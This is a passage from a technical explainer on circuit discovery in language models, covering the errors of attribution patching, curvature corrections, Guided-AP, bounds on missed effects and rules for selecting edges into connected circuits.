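$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|s|} .$$

Zhang and Wang call this the reliability score, although a high value means an unreliable estimate. The linear estimate should be accurate when the score is near 0. When the score is near 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it.

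In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia 410M, this warning, with a threshold of 0.3, caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off. These figures imply that about one estimate in six was bad. Most of the misclassified components had very small effects or changed very little between the two prompts. When the lowest quarter by either measure was left out, the score separated good estimates from bad with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97.

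### Computing the correction

The Hessian has $768^2 = 589{,}824$ entries for a single token position in GPT-2 small, which is far too many to write out. The correction requires only the vector $H\delta$, which a program can compute as follows.

1. Run the clean prompt and backpropagate the metric to get $g$, keeping a record of the backward computation.
2. Take the dot product $g^{\top}\delta$, which is a single number.
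3. Backpropagate that number. Since $\delta$ is fixed, its derivative is $H\delta$.
4. Take the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ and halve it.

Step 3 is a Hessian-vector product. Zhang and Wang measured 1.1 seconds per prompt for the corrected scores in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.4 for attribution patching. They describe getting the corrections for all components from one product, with all the changes stacked into one long vector. That saves a great deal of time, but it changes the result. Component $i$ then receives the correction

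$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j ,$$

which includes its interactions with every other component $j$. In the toy network, the shared product gives −4.5 and −2.25 for the two edges into $x$. Those are the values that EAP-IG gives with an exact average. To get the isolated effects of −5 and −2.75, a program needs a separate product for each edge.

In a real model, the interactions can be much larger than the correction itself. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026) reports that on IOI in Qwen3 8B, with all 1,152 heads included, the combined interaction curvature of a typical head was 77 times the head's own curvature. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* proves that the interactions also determine, to leading order, how much the joint effect of two edges into the same input differs from the sum of their isolated effects.

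Separate products avoid the mixing but take a long time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found in their October paper that one product took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time. Even so, exact patching may be the better way to isolate the effects of a few suspicious components.

### When one step goes too far

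A single correction assumes that the curvature at the clean input holds over the whole path, and the estimate can get worse when it doesn't. In the attention head with two tokens, suppose the gap between the tokens' scores falls from 2 to −6, which lowers the weight on the first token by 0.88. The gradient alone predicts a drop of 0.84. But the slope is changing quickly at the clean input, and extrapolating that change over a distance of 8 gives a corrected estimate of 3.40, nearly four times the true drop. The reliability score is 3, so it flags the gradient estimate even though that estimate was only about 4% off.

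In the earlier example, where the gap falls from 8 to −8, the reliability score of 8 correctly flags the error, but the correction hardly helps. The second-order term raises the predicted drop only from 0.005 to 0.05, far below the true 0.999, because the saturated softmax has almost no slope or curvature at the clean input.

Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into $K$ equal steps and measure the gradient $g_k$ and the Hessian $H_k$ again at the start of each one:

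$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \frac{1}{K}\, g_k^{\top}\delta + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top} H_k \delta \right] .$$

The bound on the error shrinks as $1/K^2$, so five steps reduce it by a factor of 25. With five steps, the predicted drops in the two examples above are 0.91 and 0.95.

The same pattern appeared on IOI in Pythia 410M, where one step raised the error from 22% to 47% and five steps lowered it to 18%. These percentages are the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. The metric was the log probability of the correct token. The table shows some of the results.

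| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
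| Gemma-2 9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

Here integrated gradients moves one head at a time from its clean output to its corrupted output in ten steps. On the two largest models it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

The corrections worked well on IOI in most models but left large errors on factual recall, and the order of the expansion can't be the only cause. Integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on IOI in Pythia 410M, the error stayed at about 18% when the steps increased from 10 to 35. Something other than too few steps must cause the remaining error, and Zhang and Wang do not identify it.

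Errors were much smaller for most components than for the top five. The median relative error for heads was between 4% and 7% in four models, and one correction lowered it to about 1%. Correction helped more for neurons when the researchers patched the input to the activation function, reducing the median error from about 35% to between 12% and 16%. When they patched the neuron's output, there was little error to correct because the estimate no longer had to pass through the activation function.

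### Curvature from the rest of the network

The curvature of a component's own activation function is easy to compute, but it is a poor guide to the curvature of the whole network. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three model families. The network's curvature was between 2 and 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Most of the curvature arises as a neuron's signal passes through the attention, normalisation and MLPs of every later layer, so repairs that target one operation, such as the softmax, can remove only part of the error.

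On a matched set of 20 prompts, the median error for heads in Pythia 410M was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the second-order correction. The figure for AtP\* comes from a reimplementation whose description of GradDrop does not match the original. GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on the largest effects in 12 of 13 tests, but this counts less against GIM because its modifications are designed to capture the combined effects of several changes.

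Attribution patching underestimates the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which belongs to the IOI circuit. Exact patching gives the head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching gives 0.174, which ranks it 27th. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected estimate is still only about half of the true effect, but it is high enough to include the head in a circuit of 20 heads. The top 20 heads in the corrected ranking are the 20 with the largest exact effects, while the uncorrected top 20 includes 19 of them.

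Changes like this affect only a few heads. Across all 144 heads, the Kendall correlation with the exact ranking was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, five steps raised the average share of the true top five heads recovered from 70% to 83%.

Zhang and Wang also computed isolated corrections for edges and used them to build circuits for six combinations of model and task. They measured faithfulness in two ways: how much of the model's performance a circuit recovered, and how far it departed from that performance in either direction. With five steps, the circuits beat those of EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six cases. But on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG's circuits recovered more performance, and plain EAP's stayed closest to the full model. More accurate isolated effects therefore do not guarantee a more faithful circuit.

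### Learning the error from exact measurements

The October paper takes a more direct approach, Guided-AP, which measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their scores to correct the scores of the rest. This works if the errors have something in common, and on a single prompt they often do. In about half of the prompts and layers that Zhang, Zheng and Wang examined in Gemma-2 9B, at least three quarters of the neurons' errors had the same sign.

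For a single prompt, the procedure is as follows.

1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every neuron in a layer, and sort the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Draw 64 neurons at random, eight from each group, and patch them exactly.
3. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect, and take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
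5. Add the median error to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.40, their median is −0.02 but their mean is 0.064, and correcting by the mean would shift most estimates the wrong way. The median gave better results than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

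The researchers compared Guided-AP with a simpler strategy that uses the same amount of time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. In Gemma-2 9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on IOI, 20% lower on subject–verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. Its error was 11% to 24% lower in Qwen3 14B and 14% to 18% lower in Qwen3 32B, where the 256 measurements cover only 1% of the neurons.

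The sample needs to be random because the neurons with the largest estimates have unusual errors that don't represent the rest. When the researchers used the median error of those neurons instead, the average error nearly doubled on the IOI and agreement tasks in Gemma-2 9B.

These gains may do little for circuit discovery. Both strategies already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, and adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate can change their order only if a program ranks them by absolute value. The errors were also already small. On IOI, they summed to 1.5% of the summed effects for plain attribution patching and 0.95% for Guided-AP. The second-order correction achieves little for individual neurons at this scale. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took 169 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.3%, while Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds and patching every neuron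 exactly took 125.

### Errors that recur across prompts

Guided-AP can also correct estimates of a component's average effect over many prompts, which is what researchers usually want. It makes 1,600 exact measurements of heads on 50 calibration prompts, records each measured head's average error, and adds this to the head's average estimate on new prompts, where it makes no exact measurements. On factual recall, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3 8B and 79% in Qwen2.5 7B, although the measurements covered fewer than a fifth of the heads. Using the measured effects themselves as the averages would have given 6 to 15 times as much error across the tasks.

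On IOI in Qwen2.5 7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it shifts the estimates in the right direction and by less than twice their true average error. If a head's estimates are too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves one of 0.15. The calibration measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were largest, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang suspect that the errors on those prompts were not representative of the errors on other prompts. The correction produced no clear gain on subject–verb agreement.

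Calibration also takes time. Where the correction helped, it was worth that time only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, using the time for exact patching was better. The six tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study had between 190 and 2,000 prompt pairs each, so many circuit studies would gain little or nothing from the correction.

Guided-AP can also use the recurring errors to choose which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt. This requires only the size of each error, not its sign, but it was less dependable. With 16 exact patches per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, it lowered the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3 8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5 7B.

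### Bounding the largest missed effect

Neither the reliability score nor Guided-AP rules out a large effect among the components that a ranking has discarded. Kramár and colleagues designed a statistical test for such effects, which sets aside the nodes with the highest AtP\* scores (1,024 in their experiments) and patches random subsets of the others. Each forward pass corrupts one subset and provides evidence about every remaining node, because each is either in the subset or outside it.

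A node's estimated effect is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that do not. Suppose these averages are 0.30 and 0.27, and their difference of 0.03 has a standard error of 0.02. With many samples, the node's effect is below $0.03 + 2.33 \times 0.02 \approx 0.077$ at 99% confidence. The test computes this limit for every remaining node and reports the largest. It needs no adjustment for the number of nodes, because the evidence for each node must separately support the reported limit.

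On one prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of many pairs, where AtP\* had missed nothing large, the bound kept tightening with more samples. Each sample can use a different pair, so the test required far fewer forward passes than patching the top 1,024 nodes exactly on every pair.

The bound depends on the assumptions that node effects roughly add up and that measured effects are close to normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found the second assumption reasonable on inspection and suggest resampling the data as a safer but slower alternative. The bound applies to each node's effect in isolation, so two nodes that can replace each other may both fall below it. The same test would work for edges, but Kramár and colleagues ran it only on nodes.

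### A model in which the estimates failed

Checks like these matter most when researchers apply attribution patching to a new kind of model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both take camera images and a written instruction and output a sequence of movements. The researchers corrupted only the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. Their metric was the model's error in predicting a recorded movement.

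The researchers took the part of each model that generates movements, patched the attention output of whole layers in the denoising direction, and compared the results with those of attribution patching. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but the correlation in π0.5 was only 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The worst disagreements in π0.5 were over the sign of the effect. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching found strongly negative ones. Leaving out the instructions involved raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they do not fully explain the failure. A linear estimate is likely to be poor for a change as large as replacing a whole layer's output, but the experiment on GR00T N1.7 also replaced whole layer outputs. The two models feed the instruction to the movement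 generator differently and have many other differences, so Wulff and Cangelosi could not isolate the cause. Their comparison required exact patches of only some of the layers, which is little work compared with an analysis built on scores unrelated to the true effects.

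## Selecting edges to form a connected circuit

Once every edge has a score, researchers still have to decide which edges form the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit discovery as two stages, scoring and selection. Most research has gone into scoring, but the selection rule determines whether the chosen edges connect the input to the output, whether the circuit contains heads that work against the right answer, and how large it is.

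In this section, a positive score means that an edge supports the right answer. This reverses the sign in the EAP formula above because many researchers, including Hanna and colleagues, score the loss $-M$ instead of the metric $M$.

### Top-n selection, pruning and greedy search

The simplest rule, which Syed and colleagues used, is to keep the $n$ edges with the largest absolute scores. This rule doesn't guarantee that the edges form a connected circuit. In a hypothetical network with an input, two components A and B, and an output, the scores entering each component have the same total as the scores leaving it because the network is linear.

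| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| B → output | 0.67 |
| input → A | 0.60 |
| input → B | 0.35 |
| A → B | 0.32 |
| A → output | 0.28 |
| input → output | 0.05 |

With $n = 2$, the rule keeps B → output and input → A, which are not connected. A's output affects nothing because A has no outgoing edge in the circuit, and B receives only corrupted values because it has no incoming edge. Deleting both nodes and their edges therefore leaves the metric unchanged. Hanna and colleagues prune such nodes recursively, since deleting one node can leave another without parents or children, and in this example the pruning leaves no edges.

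They avoid part of this problem with a greedy search that works backwards from the output.

1. Start with a circuit that contains only the output node.
2. List all unselected edges that lead into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the largest absolute score, and add its source node if the circuit does not yet contain it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has $n$ edges.

In the example, the search first adds B → output. It then adds input → B, which completes a path from input to output. It cannot add input → A at this step because A is not in the circuit.

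| Edges allowed | Top-n selection | After pruning | Greedy selection | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B → output, input → A | nothing | B → output, input → B | both edges |
| 3 | adds input → B | input → B → output | adds A → B | input → B → output |
| 4 | adds A → B | all four edges | adds input → A | all four edges |

With three edges, the greedy search adds A → B but has no room for an edge into A, so pruning removes A. Searching backwards guarantees that every node has a child but may leave some without a parent, while searching forwards from the input could leave nodes without a child. Researchers therefore prune after a greedy search too. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, pruning reduced Hanna and colleagues' 1,000-edge circuits to 807 edges for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence. A fair comparison of circuit sizes must use the counts after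 pruning.

Disconnected edges are likely in a real transformer because a node can spread its effect over many outgoing edges. A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 409. If an effect of 0.60 entered the head through one edge and left evenly through all 409, each outgoing edge would score about 0.0015 and probably not be selected.

Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than top-n selection. Mueller and colleagues tested more models and scoring methods, and in practice needed greedy search only for information flow routes, a method that scores an edge by how closely the source's output resembles the receiver's input. This method scales the scores of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. An edge into an unimportant node can then score as high as an edge into an essential one, so ranking all the edges together makes little sense.

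### Absolute or signed scores

Both rules can rank edges by absolute or signed score. Suppose four heads each have an edge to the output, with scores of 3.0, −2.5, 2.0 and 1.5, and their effects add up. The metric is 4.0 for the full model and 0 for the corrupted model, and the circuit includes all the edges into the heads. As the circuit grows, its faithfulness changes as follows.

| Output edges kept | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking |
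|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ranking by signed score adds the opposing head last, so the resulting circuits outperform the full model. Ranking by absolute score adds that head second, and the metric collapses until the remaining helpful heads are added. Hanna and colleagues still rank by absolute score to avoid leaving out heads like the Negative Name Movers.

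Mueller and colleagues rank by signed score to measure how well a method finds components that help, using the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. To measure how closely the circuits match the model, they rank by absolute score and use the area between the curve and 1. Edin and colleagues object that the second measure penalises methods for correctly detecting negative components, because the absolute ranking puts those components into the circuit and lowers its faithfulness. In the example, the absolute ranking correctly identifies the two largest effects, but the resulting two-edge circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.13.

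### Choosing the size

Researchers can fix the number of edges in advance. Mueller and colleagues test ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, so that their comparison of methods does not depend on one choice of size. Researchers who want a single circuit may instead keep every edge whose score exceeds a threshold, but a threshold that suits one task may not suit another. Syed and colleagues' example threshold of 0.077 for IOI is about half the standard deviation of the scores inside the known IOI circuit, but nearly three times the standard deviation inside the Greater-Than circuit.

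Other researchers set a faithfulness target and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias, did this for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It added 10,000 edges (less than 1% of the total) at a time, looking for a circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

The choice of target can change which model appears to have the smaller circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses EAP-IG to compare a standard model with an adversarially trained one on IOI. The standard model had the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, and the two tied at 80% and 85%. At 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 1,000. At 95%, they needed 16,000 and 2,000. These are the smallest tested sizes that reached each target, so the exact size needed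 lies between each figure and the next smaller size tested.

Testing every circuit size is slow because each test runs the circuit on the whole dataset. A binary search needs at most 15 tests for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. It first tests a circuit made of the top half of the ranked edges, then tries smaller sizes if that circuit reaches the target and larger sizes if it does not, halving the range each time until one size remains. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, used this method to find the fewest edges that gave at least 85% accuracy. Mamba is a recurrent language model, not a transformer, but its layers also add their outputs to a residual stream.

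Binary search finds the smallest sufficient prefix of the ranking only if a circuit that reaches the target continues to reach it as edges are added. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this property monotonicity. The four-head example violates it. With absolute scores and a target of 0.6, the search tests two edges, gets 0.13, and rules out everything smaller. It then tests three edges, gets 0.63, and returns three, although one edge alone scores 0.75. Missing the one-edge circuit may not matter much, because it scores well only by leaving out the opposing head.

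Without monotonicity, the search still returns a circuit that reaches the target and would miss it without its last edge, but other edges may be unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, the weakest of their four definitions of minimality. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso split each layer of their circuit into finer components, then ran ACDC on it with a very low threshold. The resulting smaller circuit's accuracy on new prompts rose to 88%, which they attribute to the removal of edges that hurt performance.

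According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), faithfulness on a single prompt can rise and fall sharply as edges are added, while average faithfulness over many prompts rises more steadily. A very small circuit may compute a different function from the model and still happen to give the same output on one prompt. Adding edges can then bring the two functions closer overall while moving their outputs apart on that prompt.

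A step-by-step search doesn't rely on monotonicity. *The Validation Gap* (2025) starts with the 100 edges with the largest absolute scores and adds 20 at a time until faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. Reaching a circuit of 1,000 edges this way takes 46 tests. The upper limit excludes circuits that outperform the model, but one step can take faithfulness from 98% to 102% and miss the range. The search also stops at the first circuit within the range, which may be there by coincidence.

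### Unstable signs and a share of positive edges

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's scores and changed only the selection stage. They had noticed that some edges' scores changed sign depending on the prompts used. Across ten samples of the data, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice questions. These figures exclude edges whose average score was almost zero.

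To remove unstable edges, they used bootstrapping, which draws new datasets from the original one with replacement, each as large as the original. They scored every edge on $\tau = 10$ such datasets and computed the mean $\mu_e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ of its ten scores. They then kept the edge only if the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

lay entirely beyond a fixed threshold on the positive or negative side. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an interval from −0.011 to 0.051. It includes zero, so they would drop the edge.

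Nikankin and colleagues call this a 95% confidence interval, but it is too narrow. The spread of an edge's scores across bootstrap datasets already estimates the uncertainty of its average score, so the usual interval would be $\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\sigma_e$, or −0.078 to 0.118 in the example. Dividing by $\sqrt{\tau}$ shrinks the interval with every additional bootstrap dataset, so with enough of them, almost any edge with a mean beyond the threshold would pass.

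Their second change is a compromise between signed and absolute ranking. They fill a share $\rho$ of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, then fill the rest with the remaining edges that have the largest absolute scores. For a 1,000-edge circuit with $\rho = 0.6$, they take the 600 edges with the highest positive scores and then the 400 largest remaining edges of either sign. This limits how many edges with negative scores can enter the circuit. The best ratio differed between models and tasks, so they had to tune it for each combination.

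### Selection as an integer linear program

A greedy search considers one edge at a time, so it can pass over a weak edge that leads to a strong one. In the three-edge example, it has no room for input → A by the time A joins the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues therefore replaced it with an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and whole-number variables. Let $x_e$ be 1 if the circuit includes edge $e$, let $y_v$ be 1 if it includes node $v$, and let both be 0 otherwise. With $a_e$ for the edge's score, $s$ for the input node, $t$ for the output node and $k$ for the edge budget, the program is

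$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_e a_e x_e \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_e x_e \le k \\
& y_s = y_t = 1 \\
& x_e \le y_u \ \text{ and } \ x_e \le y_v && \text{for every edge } e \text{ from } u \text{ to } v \\
& \sum_{e \text{ leaving } u} x_e \ge y_u && \text{for every node } u \ne t \\
& \sum_{e \text{ entering } v} x_e \ge y_v && \text{for every node } v \ne s \\
& \sum_{e:\,a_e > 0} x_e \ge \rho k && \text{(optional)}.
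\end{aligned}
$$

The third line of constraints allows an edge only if the circuit contains both of its ends. The next two require every node except the output to have a child and every node except the input to have a parent. Because a transformer's graph has no cycles, every node in the solution must then lie on a path from the input to the output, so the solution needs no pruning. The last constraint sets the minimum share of positive edges. It matters mainly when the objective uses absolute scores, because with signed scores the program would include a negative edge only to connect others.

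Solving such programs becomes slow as the number of edges grows, so Nikankin and colleagues tested only three smaller models, the largest being Gemma-2 2B. On the test sets, the program with a minimum positive share matched the full model more closely than greedy selection did in four of six combinations of model and task. With bootstrapping instead, the program found better-performing circuits, also in four of six combinations, though most gains were small.

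Bootstrapping may have contributed more than the program. On the validation sets, adding bootstrapping to greedy selection improved performance in all six combinations, while replacing greedy selection with the program did so in only two. But bootstrapping also moved the circuits further from the full model's behaviour in four of the six. All three changes together also increased this distance in four of the six, although Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges and mixing positive with high-magnitude ones may bring a circuit closer to the whole model.

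In early experiments, the program achieved much higher total scores than greedy selection, but its circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores do not reflect the edges' true importance. The small linear network suggests another reason, since its scores are exact. With three edges, the program chooses input → A → B → output, whose scores add up to 1.59. Greedy selection and pruning leave input → B → output, with a total of 1.02. But the longer path carries 0.32 of the network's total effect of 1.00 and the shorter one carries 0.35, so the program's circuit is less faithful despite its extra edge. Adding up edge scores favours long paths because it counts an effect again at every edge. The most faithful three-edge circuit adds input → output to the shorter path and reaches 0.40, with a total score of 1.07. Finding it requires measuring the edges' combined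 effect instead of adding up their separate scores.

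## Searching over sets of edges

Ranking edges by score assumes that an edge has the same effect whatever else is in the circuit. This can fail even when every score is exact, because exact patching tests each edge with all the others clean, whereas testing a circuit corrupts most edges at once. Several methods therefore evaluate edges with other edges already corrupted. These methods take more compute than EAP, and most of the recent ones use EAP or EAP-IG to reduce this.

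### How exact scores pick the wrong edges

In the toy network, $M = 3u + x^2$ with $x = u + w$, corrupting the two edges into $x$ separately gives drops in the metric that add up to 7.75, but corrupting both together lowers it by only 6.75. Because $x^2$ is steeper when $x$ is large, corrupting one edge reduces the effect of corrupting the other. Corrupting $u \to x$ lowers the metric by 5 while $w \to x$ is clean, but by only 4 once $w \to x$ is corrupted.

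The overlap doesn't change the order of the edges here, but it would if the direct edge from $u$ to the output had a weight of 4.5 instead of 3. That edge would then add 4.5 to the metric regardless of the other edges, and the exact scores would still rank it below $u \to x$. Suppose the circuit may contain only one of the three edges. Keeping $u \to x$ gives a metric of $2.5^2 = 6.25$, while keeping the direct edge gives $4.5 + 1.5^2 = 6.75$. The direct edge is the better choice despite its lower score, because it brings the metric closer to the full model's 13.5.

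Backup components cause a worse failure. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as OR gates and studies them in a purpose-built one-layer transformer. In that model, two heads each output 1, and the next node applies a function to their sum $x$. Removing a head sets its contribution to 0.

| Gate | Function | Both heads | One head removed | Both removed |
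|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\max(0, x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER (second head outputs 1.5) | $\max(0, x)$ | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 |

Removing either head of the OR gate alone doesn't change the output, but removing both destroys it. Exact patching therefore gives each head's edge a score of 0. EAP does too, because the function is flat at the clean value $x = 2$. A circuit made of the highest-scoring edges therefore leaves out both. Denoising finds the OR gate's edges but misses those of the AND gate.

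ACDC and Edge Pruning, described below, each keep one of the two OR edges. Which edge they keep depends on the order of testing in ACDC and on the starting values in Edge Pruning.

EAP-IG should do better than EAP here, although Chen and colleagues did not test it. If both heads' outputs rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, the slope of the OR function is 1 until $x$ reaches 1, then 0. The slope averages one half over the path, so each edge scores −0.5 and the two scores add up to the joint effect of −1. If the slope is instead averaged over the usual five points, each edge scores −0.4.

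Chen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in GPT-2 small on IOI. They ran each discovery method in both directions and labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but that partly follows from the labelling, since noising had not found those edges. The labels also depend on the noising and denoising circuits being about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, many ADDER edges are labelled AND.

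Most OR gates found with ACDC received edges from heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads were backups for one another. For example, several Induction Heads, which help to detect the repeated name, fed one S-Inhibition Head.

Their remedy is to combine the two directions. For EAP, the score becomes

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \left[ \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}} \right],$$

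which is twice the score from averaging the clean and corrupted gradients, the baseline that Hanna and colleagues had compared with EAP-IG. For circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, the combined score made EAP's circuits clearly more faithful, while those of ACDC and Edge Pruning changed little. This fits the toy model, in which EAP was the only method that lost both edges of the OR gate.

### Running ACDC on what EAP leaves

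Syed and colleagues had already suggested accounting for joint effects by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining subgraph. They tested this on Docstring, varying the two methods' thresholds independently. At comparable false-positive rates, the combination recovered more of the known circuit than EAP alone. EAP had greatly overestimated some edges on this task, and ACDC can remove such edges because it patches them exactly. But the comparison did not include ACDC alone, which had outperformed EAP on Docstring, so it does not show whether running EAP first improves the circuit ACDC finds.

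EAP mainly saves compute. ACDC takes up to one forward pass per edge, so if EAP keeps 3,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, running ACDC on those takes at most 3,000 passes, about a tenth as many as on the full set. Syed and colleagues did not report a runtime or a final circuit size for the two methods combined.

When edges back each other up, it matters that EAP runs before ACDC, because ACDC only removes edges and cannot restore one that EAP has discarded. On the full graph, ACDC would keep one edge of an OR gate, but if EAP has dropped both, ACDC starts from a subgraph in which the behaviour is broken. A loose EAP threshold reduces this risk, but ACDC then needs more forward passes.

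### Learning a mask over all edges

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts all the edges together. It uses the formula of the circuit test, in which node $v$ receives $\sum_e [\, i_e z_u + (1-i_e) z'_u \,]$, but lets each mask value $i_e$ lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only the masks. With $P$ for the full model's output distribution, $Q_i$ for the masked model's, $|C|$ and $|G|$ for the number of edges in the circuit and the full graph, and $c$ for the required sparsity, the problem is

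$$\min_i \ \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q_i) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c .$$

To enforce the constraint, the method adds a penalty to the loss. If $s$ is the current sparsity and $t$ the target, the penalty is

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2 .$$

Gradient descent changes the masks to lower the total loss, while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ so that the penalty grows if the masks fall short of the target. In GPT-2 small, the target rises over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the model loses edges a few at a time.

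Masks could settle at values such as 0.4, which would leave no clear circuit. Edge Pruning therefore draws each mask at random from a distribution whose position it learns. It stretches the drawn value from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it back to between 0 and 1, so anything originally below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and anything above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. At the end, a threshold turns the remaining fractions into 0 or 1. Edge Pruning also uses a second set of masks to switch off whole nodes, because training with edge masks alone often failed to reach high sparsity.

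The OR gate shows why this captures joint effects. If $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the masks on its two edges, the output stays at 1 as long as $i_1 + i_2 \ge 1$. At first neither mask affects the output, so the sparsity penalty lowers both. Once their sum falls below 1, the divergence rises and counteracts the penalty. The penalty counts edges that are not fully removed, so it is smaller for keeping one whole edge than for keeping half of each.

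Each node now receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted signals, so the program can no longer keep one running total for the residual stream. It has to store every earlier output separately, which takes more memory.

Bhaskar and colleagues timed the three methods on IOI in GPT-2 small at 96.6% sparsity, which leaves about 1,100 edges. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the full model and the runtime on one H100 GPU.

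| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 18,783 s | 0.88, 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 s | 3.66, 43 s | 3.78, 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 2,756 s | 0.22, 2,931 s | 0.20, 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning's runtime hardly changes as the dataset grows because it always takes 3,000 steps of 32 examples, whereas EAP processes the whole dataset and is slower with 100,000 examples. EAP could use a sample of the examples instead and would lose little, since its divergence did not improve with more data.

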